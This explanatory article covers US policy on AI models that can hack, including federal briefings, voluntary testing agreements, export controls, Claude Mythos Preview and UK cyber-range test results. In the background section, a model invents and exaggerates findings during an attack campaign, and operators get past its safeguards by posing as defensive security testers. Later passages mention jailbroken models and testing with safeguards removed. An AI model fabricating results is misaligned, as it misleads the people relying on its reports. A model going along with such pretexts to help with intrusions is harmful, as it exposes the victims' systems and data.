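# US government policy on AI models that can hack: briefings, testing and secrecy

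## Background: the agencies, their powers and the models in question

US government policy on AI models that can hack concerns a small number of systems, built by private companies, that can find and exploit flaws in software. They are among the frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their hacking skill is dual-use, meaning the same model could help a hospital repair its network or help a foreign spy service break in. Federal officials want to know what a new model can do before thousands of people have it, but since January 2025 no general federal rule has required developers to tell them. Officials rely largely on what companies volunteer and on tests that companies permit, along with a few older powers that Congress wrote for exports and government networks. Much of what they learn is classified or commercially confidential, so the public often hears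 of it late and in part.

### From a flaw to an intrusion

An attacker breaking into a computer network first surveys the target to learn which machines are reachable from the internet and what software they run (reconnaissance). The attacker then looks for a vulnerability, a mistake in the software or its settings that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended. The most valuable vulnerabilities are zero-days, which the software's maker does not yet know about and for which no fix exists. To use a vulnerability, the attacker needs an exploit, a piece of code or a specially crafted input that triggers the flaw and gives the attacker a foothold. From there the attacker gathers passwords and keys, uses them to move from machine to machine ("lateral movement") and copies out valuable data. A model has offensive cyber capability to the extent that it can find vulnerabilities, write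 exploits and carry out intrusions.

Until 2025, the known misuse of language models consisted mostly of improving phishing messages, translating text and writing malicious code faster. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) dates the change to a campaign that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators built a control program around Anthropic's coding agent, told the model that it was doing defensive security testing, and used it for an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against roughly thirty organisations. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. The model also exaggerated some findings and invented others, so the operators had to check its work by hand. Most of this account comes from Anthropic, whose own product was abused.

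According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half the steps of a simulated attack on a company network. Eighteen months earlier, the best public models had made almost no progress. A full attempt cost about £65. No public model had yet finished the simulation, but stronger models completed a similar one within months. The campaigns seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords, and a well-maintained network still offers real protection.

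An AI model can use the same skill to help fix software or break into it. Suppose a clinic lets patients view their appointments at a web address that ends in a patient number. A patient who changes the last digit sees a stranger's record, because the programmer forgot to check who is asking. A model that reads the clinic's code can find the missing check. When the clinic's technician asks for proof, the model writes a ten-line script that requests one record after another. The technician adds the check and runs the script again to confirm that it fails. A thief who asks the model for the same script before the fix can use it to copy every patient's record.

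Developers cannot tell from a script alone whether the user wants to fix a security hole or exploit it. The safeguards they add to their models, such as trained refusals, filters and limits on access, therefore depend partly on a guess about the user. The operators of the 2025 campaign got past these safeguards by posing as testers. A clinic that gets a model a month before a thief does can close the hole first, so developers and officials argue over "trusted partners", organisations that get a model early to repair their own systems.

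### Who does what in Washington

Federal law splits the government's own computers into national security systems and civilian systems. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* summarises the statute's definition of national security systems as those that carry intelligence, command military forces or form part of weapons. The National Security Agency (NSA), which also gathers foreign signals intelligence, protects these systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian federal systems and helps the private owners of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. CISA's strongest tool is the binding operational directive, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes it uses to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems. A directive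 can force an agency to install a patch by a deadline, but it does not apply to the release of a commercial AI model.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is mainly responsible for testing commercial models, which it does with the developer's consent. The department also houses the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and can forbid the export of models.

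| Body | Task | Legal power that bears on AI models |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Foreign signals intelligence; protection of national security systems | Authority over the security of those systems; tests a company's model by agreement |
| CISA | Protection of civilian federal systems; help for critical infrastructure | Binding directives to civilian agencies about their own systems |
| National Cyber Director | Coordination of national cybersecurity policy from the White House | Advice and coordination; no power to regulate developers |
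| CAISI | Evaluation of AI models; industry's point of contact | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| BIS | Export controls on dual-use goods and technology | Can demand a licence before a company provides controlled technology to foreign persons |
| Director of National Intelligence | Leadership of the intelligence agencies, including their work on foreign AI | Authority over intelligence priorities and a say in contracts for intelligence systems |
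| Congressional committees for homeland security, intelligence and commerce | Oversight of the agencies; drafting of laws | Hearings and subpoenas; a new duty on developers needs an act of Congress |

Congress divides oversight the same way. The homeland security committees oversee CISA, and the intelligence committees oversee the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence, mostly in closed session. The Senate commerce committee and the House science committee oversee NIST. A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026), dated 16 June, would require the Commerce Secretary to set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" in NIST within 60 days of enactment. The draft addresses a weakness in CAISI's position, since a Commerce Secretary gave it its present name and tasks by announcement and a later secretary could change them in the same way.

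### Learning about a model and stopping it

Officials can learn about a model through a briefing from its developer. This is quick and costs the government nothing, and the company may share details that no outsider could find. But officials hear the company's own account at a time the company chooses, and agencies that aren't invited may hear nothing.

Government tests provide evidence independent of a model's developer. CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI that include pre-deployment testing (testing before a developer releases a model to outside users), according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements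 Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. All five companies take part voluntarily. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the new agreements allow work in classified settings. Testers can therefore use secret knowledge of how real attackers work, but outsiders may never see the results.

Under a legal duty to report, developers would have to hand over specified facts whether or not they wanted to, and officials could compare companies.

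None of this gives anyone the power to block or delay a model's release. An official who sees an alarming test result can contact the company but has no legal means to act on it. President Trump left this unchanged in Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which sets up voluntary early access and rules out mandatory licensing. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) interpreted the order as seeking "visibility" without a formal approval process.

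Export control is the main exception. In June 2026, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed licences to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals inside the United States. The company had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and the export control temporarily had the effect of a domestic product recall.

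The government also has leverage as a customer. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump told national security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's policy on AI in national security. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. The threat of losing contracts could put heavy pressure on a developer that does a lot of defence work, but the developer could still sell its model to everyone else.

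### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) created a reporting duty that lasted a little under fifteen months. The order gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring information from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. The dangerous abilities in the definition of such a model included enabling powerful offensive cyber operations through "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" against many kinds of target. A model with dangerous abilities counted even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

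Companies had to report to the government on a continuing basis about their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and how they protected training and weights from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers to find dangerous behaviour. Until NIST had written guidance for these tests, companies had to hand over any results they already had on, among other things, discovering software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. Officials would therefore have heard of a powerful model while it was still being trained, or even planned.

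Biden's order used computing power as a provisional measure of which models fell under the reporting duty. It covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetical steps), or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters also had to report if a cluster's theoretical maximum speed reached 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

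This kind of threshold is practical because a developer knows its computing budget before training starts, but it is a poor guide to hacking ability. Two models trained with equal computing power can differ widely in their skill at writing exploits, and a better training method can produce a dangerous ability with less computing power than the threshold. The order allowed for this by telling the Commerce Secretary to define better technical conditions and keep them up to date. The later Executive Order 14409 starts from measured cyber ability instead.

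The legal basis for the reporting duty was the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, describes as a Cold War-era law granting the president powers to ensure the nation's defence. Biden could rely on it without a new vote in Congress, so the duty could be imposed quickly and removed just as quickly. The reporting section required only disclosure and gave the government no power to delay a release, whatever the reports showed.

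### The 2024 division of testing work

A year later, in October 2024, Biden divided the work of testing AI models among agencies in a national security memorandum, NSM-25 (White House, 2024). The AI Safety Institute, the NIST office that later became CAISI, was to lead voluntary, unclassified tests of frontier models before release and act as the government's main contact with developers. It had 180 days to try to test at least two models for, among other dangers, their capacity to aid offensive cyber operations. The NSA's AI Security Center had 120 days to develop the ability to run rapid classified tests of how much a misused model could speed up such operations. The Department of Energy was made responsible for nuclear risks, and CISA for applying the institute's guidance to critical infrastructure.

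The memorandum also gave agencies that ran or paid for safety tests 30 days to share the results with the institute, subject to the rules on classified material. The institute had to report to the President at least once a year on what the tests had found, whether the problems needed fixing and whether the testing methods were adequate. If an agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would send the finding and recommendations to the developer, but the government could not require the developer to act on them.

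A new administration inherited most of these deadlines. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, one of 78 orders and memoranda listed in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). This removed the basis for the reporting duty. He left NSM-25 in place that day but told his National Security Advisor to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which to rescind.

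### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presents the change as a break with using security to justify regulation, but much of the institute's cyber testing role carried over. CAISI would remain in NIST, serve as industry's main contact, sign voluntary agreements and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biden's memorandum had also listed risks to civil rights and risks from systems that act autonomously, which Lutnick's list omits. He also gave CAISI the new tasks of assessing foreign rivals' systems, including checking them for hidden backdoors, and working regularly with BIS.

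The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) followed in July. It supports testing American models on the grounds that the United States leads in AI, so the dangers in its frontier models are likely to preview what foreign adversaries will soon have. The plan recommends that CAISI evaluate frontier systems for national security risks in partnership with their developers and with help from agencies that have expertise in cyber and weapons risks. It also recommends that CAISI help build and update the tests, and that federal agencies, including CAISI, recruit leading AI researchers. It proposes a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, through which critical infrastructure owners would share information about AI-related threats. These recommendations are addressed to agencies, and none requires a company to submit a model.

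### What remains of the 2024 memorandum

None of NSM-25 remains in legal force. Trump's NSPM-11, dated 5 June 2026, "rescinds and replaces" it and its associated guidance. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), blames the old memorandum for "ideological mandates" and for dependence on single vendors. Both complaints concern how the government buys and uses AI, not how testing work is divided.

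Some of that division remains, but on a different basis. CAISI keeps its role under Lutnick's statement and the Action Plan. The new memorandum names the NSA's AI Security Center as a channel for partnerships with "willing" companies, which may include joint red-team exercises. The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence also had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard testing methods for review by the National Cyber Director and the President's science adviser. Those methods seem meant mainly for AI that the national security agencies will use themselves, rather than for assessing what a member of the public could do with a commercially available model.

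The public text of the White House memorandum, NSPM-11, omits other parts of the 2024 scheme. It has no 30-day rule for sharing test results with CAISI, requires no yearly report to the President on what the tests found, and mentions neither CAISI nor the Commerce Department. Executive Order 14409, signed three days earlier, partly fills the gap with a classified process for measuring cyber ability. Trump also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum, due by 3 September 2026, so readers of the public text cannot tell whether the NSA still has standing orders to test commercial models for their use in attacks.

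## Claude Mythos Preview: how officials were briefed

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the general public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it had already found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company had told some officials about the model before the announcement, although no law required it to. Over the next two months, knowledge of the model spread unevenly through Washington, with the NSA using it while CISA had only heard about it.

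### Project Glasswing

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing so that outside organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in their own code and in open-source code before attackers had a comparable model. Eleven organisations joined at the launch, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws it could disclose.

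Anthropic chose which partners got access to the model, and some security experts and open-source developers objected that every defender should have it. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune (2026) that he was struck by how much everyone depended on the judgment of a few private actors who do not answer to the public.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Many work in power, water and healthcare, which the first group had barely covered. By then the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October Anthropic announced that it would move Glasswing members into one tier of a wider access programme for security professionals.

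### Before and around the announcement

The main contacts on the public record run from March to mid-May 2026:

| Date | Audience | Briefer | Setting | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to early April | Senior federal officials, CISA and CAISI | Anthropic | Private talks | The model's use in attack and defence |
| About 31 March | Heads of Anthropic, Alphabet, OpenAI, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike | Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent, who put the questions | Conference call | Security of AI models; response to cyberattacks |
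| 7 April | Heads of five large banks | Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Powell | Closed meeting at the Treasury | Risk to banks from Mythos and similar models |
| 17 April | White House chief of staff Wiles and Bessent | Anthropic chief executive Amodei | White House meeting | Government use of the model; the company's plans |
| 23 April | House Homeland Security Committee staff | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | Two classified briefings | New models and critical infrastructure |
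| 28 April | California public bodies | The state's cybersecurity centre | Public bulletin | Risks of the model; advice on defence |
| 7 and 8 May | Agency chief information officers | Anthropic | Briefing sessions | Defence against AI-powered attacks |
| 13 May | House Homeland Security Committee members | Anthropic | Closed session with live demonstration | How the model finds flaws |
| By mid-May | Senators Warner and Cotton | General Rudd, head of the NSA | Undisclosed | Mythos; no details at the time |

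The public first learned of the warnings from the press. On 29 March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately telling top officials that its unreleased model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Fortune had also obtained an unpublished company blog post that described the model as far ahead of all others in cyber ability.

An Anthropic official later said that the company had briefed senior officials on the model's full capabilities "prior to any external release", and that the discussions had included CISA and CAISI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026). If "external release" means the first access by partners, the briefing took place in March or earlier, because many partners had been using the model for several weeks by 7 April. If it means the announcement, the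 briefing could have been as late as the first days of April.

Nearly every account of these early briefings also comes from Anthropic. The company gave the same version to Platformer for *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that co-founder Jack Clark had publicly confirmed that the administration knew about Mythos. CISA declined to comment on the model. The press coverage therefore establishes that officials received a warning, but not how detailed it was or what the officials asked.

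Vance and Bessent questioned the heads of AI and security companies a week before Mythos was released, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which relied on a CNBC report. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* adds Elon Musk to the participants and puts the call in the week when Bloomberg reported that unauthorised users had reached Mythos through an outside vendor, which was around 21 April. CNBC published its story on 10 April, so either TheWrap has the wrong week or Vance held two calls.

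On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Powell gathered the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs at the Treasury. They wanted the banks to know about the risk and take precautions, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the worry was about the whole financial system, not the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. Reuters confirmed the meeting through its own sources in a story RTÉ published as *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks*. JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not attend, but his bank was already a Glasswing partner. By May, four of the five banks at the meeting also had access, according to TheWrap's list.

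Officials and Anthropic described the decision to withhold the model differently. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said on Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". In its announcement, Anthropic did not mention such an agreement and said that wider release of models this capable depended on better safeguards, which it still had to develop. TheWrap also noted reports that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause expanding access, a request the company was free to refuse.

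### The Pentagon dispute and the search for access

Anthropic was suing the government while it briefed officials. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded freedom to use them for any lawful purpose. In February Trump wrote on social media that his administration would not do business with Anthropic again. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which *White House Chief of Staff Meets with Anthropic CEO* (Associated Press, 2026) calls unprecedented for an American company. The label required military contractors to remove Anthropic's software from their work for the Pentagon.

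In March, Judge Rita Lin blocked enforcement of Trump's order to all agencies, but in the week of the Mythos announcement an appeals court declined to suspend the Pentagon's label. Anthropic could therefore deal with civilian agencies but could not win Pentagon contracts.

Those agencies soon asked whether they could use Mythos Preview. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, replied by email that it was looking into it, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. One administration official told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's models. The Treasury and the Department of Energy help to protect the financial system and the electricity grid, so they could use the model to learn where companies were vulnerable.

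The meeting of 17 April was meant to find a way forward. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that both sides wanted to keep the Pentagon fight separate from Anthropic's dealings with the rest of the government. A White House official told the Associated Press that any technology would need a period of technical evaluation before federal use. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026) reported that the White House called the meeting introductory and productive, and planned similar talks with other AI companies. When reporters asked Trump about the meeting that day, he said he had "no idea".

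Axios named Wiles, Bessent and Amodei as participants. Its account does not mention National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, although he was leading the administration's response to the new models and was among the officials negotiating access for civilian agencies.

The NSA did not have to wait for those negotiations. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the NSA, published two days after the meeting, reported that the agency was one of the Mythos recipients that Anthropic had not named publicly. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had blacklisted Anthropic. The department has said that it used Mythos to find vulnerabilities despite the blacklisting. CAISI was reportedly also testing the model.

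Anthropic had briefed CISA but not given it access to the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on CISA, published on 21 April. Security teams at banks and utilities often look to CISA to tell them which threats to deal with first. Without access, CISA's staff could not use the model to check Anthropic's claims or work out what to advise.

The reason for the delay is unclear. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and Trump had proposed cutting its budget by as much as $707 million. The dispute may also have played a part. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) described the subject as a "hot potato" for officials. At the end of April the White House was still negotiating and only some agencies had the model, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Cyber Command, which runs the military's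 cyber operations, was building systems that could switch between different suppliers' models so that its operators would not depend on one company.

Anthropic itself briefed agency chief information officers, who run their agencies' computer systems. Its sessions on 7 and 8 May covered defence against attacks that use models such as Mythos Preview, Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* reported. A week later Nick Polk, who heads federal cybersecurity at OMB, said the government was still working out the full implications of such models. The federal chief information officer was trying to speed them through FedRAMP, the government's security approval programme for cloud services, so that agencies could start testing them, according to MeriTalk.

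CISA received full access to Mythos Preview only around the second week of June, two months after the announcement, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). Cairncross's office had still not given the agency clear rules for using the model. Federal technology leaders had complained privately that the office had not briefed them properly on using the model to scan for flaws. At about the same time, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on its successor, Mythos 5.

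### What Congress heard, and what a briefing can show

The first known sessions on the new cyber models were two classified briefings for House Homeland Security Committee staff. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* dates them to a Thursday in the same week as another committee event on Wednesday, 22 April. OpenAI was then offering its own security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, with different levels of access for different users. A committee aide said the sessions covered OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models, the security of critical infrastructure and Chinese efforts to copy American AI. OpenAI also briefed other House and Senate committees and the White House that week.

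In a classified setting, officials can mention which agencies use a model or what they know about foreign hackers, and a company can be franker about unfixed flaws. But the company is still describing its own product, and staff who hear the account cannot repeat it to an outside expert who might notice what is missing.

The 22 April event involved different models. Researchers from a Department of Homeland Security centre on terrorism let House members type questions into "jailbroken" models, which lack the usual trained refusals. The demonstration dealt largely with planning terrorist attacks, and the researchers concealed the models' names, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026). It showed how a model behaves without safeguards, but gave no evidence about Mythos Preview's hacking skill.

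On 13 May, committee members watched Mythos Preview work through software vulnerabilities. Logan Graham, from the Anthropic team that tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, and Josh Tilstra, from the company's national security policy team, led the session. Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) reported that members asked whether the Pentagon's label was affecting the use of AI in other agencies, including CISA.

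CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, and both leaders of its cybersecurity subcommittee, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, were absent. Ogles planned a hearing on Mythos, and committee Democrats asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic.

A live demonstration shows that a model can do something at least once. If a model finds a serious flaw in ten minutes in a file-sharing program that the presenter chose, the audience still does not know whether the model failed on forty other programs that week, how much the attempts cost, or whether the model could get past the defences of a real company's network.

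An agency that tries the model on its own systems can answer many of these questions itself. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies ran such a trial on classified government systems through Project Glasswing, according to an Associated Press report summarised by Reuters in The Standard's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports*. The agencies could then combine the results with secret intelligence about foreign hackers in a classified assessment. Such an assessment is better evidence than a company's presentation, but very few people see it.

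General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, briefed Mark Warner and Tom Cotton, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee. Warner gave no details in May. On 11 June he told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", and attributed this to Rudd, according to the Associated Press story on KIRO 7. Warner was arguing for mandatory testing before release. Social media users then spread the quotation without its context, according to Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

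An unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a narrower account, saying that the model had identified some vulnerabilities within hours but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Finding a flaw is only an early step in an intrusion. The NSA declined to comment, and outsiders cannot tell whether Warner's account or the official's is more accurate.

The choice of testing agency also affects which congressional committees learn the results. In May the administration was debating whether the Commerce Department or the intelligence agencies should lead in evaluating new models. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for spy agencies to lack early access but also wanted a role for Commerce, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026).

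### The company's word and the suspicion of marketing

State officials had less information than Congress. California's Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC) published its bulletin for public bodies, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), on 28 April. The bulletin lists as sources Anthropic's own overview of the model, Reuters, and the security firms Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks, but no federal assessment. Cal-CSIC cited Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner, for Anthropic's description of the model.

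The bulletin also dates the limited release to 14 April, a week later than the date given by Anthropic's page and the Associated Press. Its practical advice is still sound. It recommends patching critical flaws faster, dividing networks so that an intruder cannot move freely, and changing default passwords.

This dependence on Anthropic worried people who doubted its motives, since an AI company can gain customers and influence if officials believe its model is uniquely powerful. A presenter in WNYC's *Cybersecurity Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos Model* recalled that Katie Miller, a former government adviser and aide to Elon Musk, had suggested Anthropic was running a "giant public relations scheme". An administration official accused the company of "fear tactics" and told Axios that it was using Mythos to win friends in the government. The timing made this somewhat more plausible, because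 Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon's label in court and its chief executive was at the White House ten days after the announcement.

David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI and a prominent critic of Anthropic, took the cyber claims seriously. He said on his podcast that people always had to ask whether the company's warnings were a tactic, but that this one was "more on the real side". He reasoned that as a model gets better at writing code, it also gets better at finding bugs, some of which are vulnerabilities, and that a model that finds several vulnerabilities can combine them into an exploit. This reasoning makes the general trend believable without relying on Anthropic's word, but it cannot show how far Mythos Preview had advanced.

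Outsiders could check part of the evidence. Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. OpenBSD's maintainers fixed the flaw. The maintainers of the video software FFmpeg and of the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most servers, also fixed flaws that Anthropic had reported.

About 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities still had no patch in mid-April, according to Cyber Daily, so publishing their details would have helped attackers. For many of them, Anthropic instead published a cryptographic hash of its description of the flaw. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and nobody can practically recover the text from it. Once the software's maker has fixed a flaw, Anthropic can release the description, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the company wrote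 it by April and hasn't changed it since. Until then, the hash doesn't let anyone judge whether the flaw is real or serious.

The UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests and called the model a "step up" over earlier ones. But Clark told a conference in April that Mythos was not a "special model". He expected other companies to have similar systems within months, and Chinese open-weight models to match them a year to eighteen months later. Anthropic could not brief officials on what those other developers' models would be able to do.

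## Government tests of hacking ability: Mythos Preview and Kimi K3

Independent tests let officials compare models from different developers under the same conditions, which no company's briefing can do. Much of the independent public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tracked the cyber skills of AI models since 2023 and publishes many of its results.

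### How a cyber test works

Testers first need access to the model, ideally with its safeguards reduced or switched off. A model that refuses to write exploits will score low even if it is very skilled, and an attacker who gets around the refusals could use that skill. According to NIST, developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none.

A language model only produces text, so testers then connect it to a program, called a scaffold or harness, that runs the model's commands on a test computer and returns the output. The model reads the output and writes its next command, repeating this until it succeeds or uses up its budget. Testers set the budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A larger budget lets the model try more approaches.

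The first tasks usually test one skill at a time, in the style of a hacking contest called "capture the flag". Testers hide a short secret text, the flag, on a deliberately weak system. For example, the flag might be in a file that only a website's administrator can open, and the model must find the programming mistake that exposes the file. AISI's suite has 96 such tasks at four levels, the hardest of which suit specialists with ten or more years of experience. The tasks cover finding and exploiting flaws, working out how a finished program works without its source code (reverse engineering), attacking websites and breaking weak cryptography.

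Testers use a simulated network, called a cyber range, to see whether a model can combine these skills. AISI's main range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four segments. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and works through 32 steps, from surveying the machines to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The testers count the steps the model completes and record whether it reaches the end.

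Testers repeat each test because a model makes different choices from one run to the next. AISI now usually allows five attempts at each single-skill task and ten at the cyber range. Someone should also read the records of these runs, since a model can succeed by brute force or fail because the task is faulty. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, notes that this can mean reading hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning.

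### Mythos Preview on a simulated company network

Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of the expert-level tasks in the tests that AISI published in April 2026. No model had solved any of them before April 2025. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step test. It did so in 3 of 10 runs, each with a budget of 100 million tokens, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16.

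Mythos Preview did not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the computers that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial controls.

In May AISI tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development. It finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 runs and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reported that Anthropic had also given the newer checkpoint to its partners. Officials who relied on the April figures would have underestimated the model those partners were using. A single government test before release can miss this kind of improvement.

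OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 runs, the same result as the first Mythos Preview checkpoint. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics had already argued that Anthropic was exaggerating, because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of other cyber tests.

"The Last Ones" is easier to attack than a well-run company network. It has no defenders watching for intruders and no defensive software, and a model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. Its designers also built in a path from the first step to the last. The lack of a penalty matters because Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in March that attacks by the models of the time were noisy and fairly easy to detect, as Woodward and Rogoyski note. On a monitored network, a security team might have removed the intruder after three steps.

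AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended company networks that the attacker has already entered. It plans harder ranges with active monitoring and simulated incident response. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders, because models may soon solve nearly all the single-skill tasks.

### What ten runs can establish

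Three successes in ten runs give a measured success rate of 30 per cent, but the true rate could be very different. The Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard method for small samples, puts it between about 7 and 65 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If the true rate were at the low end, a ten-run test would produce three or more successes only about once in forty times, and if it were at the high end, three or fewer would be about as rare.

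The interval for the newer checkpoint's six successes runs from about 26 to 88 per cent, so the two intervals overlap widely. If both versions had a true success rate of 45 per cent, their results would still differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. "Cooling Tower" is better evidence that the newer version had improved, because the earlier one never finished it.

An attacker needs only one successful run. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.3 and ten runs, this is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. At the bottom of the interval, with p at 0.07, it is still about 52 per cent.

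Real attempts are not fully independent. The same obstacle may stop every attempt, and a failed attempt may alert the defenders, who then strengthen the network before the next one. But an attacker can keep the passwords and access gained in a failed attempt. RAND observed one model building on another's earlier progress, which saved time and money.

This makes it hard to set a threshold. If officials required special controls for any model that finished the range in at least five of ten runs, a model with a true success rate of 30 per cent would fall below the threshold in about 85 per cent of tests. Yet an attacker using that model would almost certainly succeed at least once in ten tries. A model with a true success rate of 10 per cent would fail all ten runs about a third of the time, but an attacker with thirty tries would have a 96 per cent chance of at least one success.

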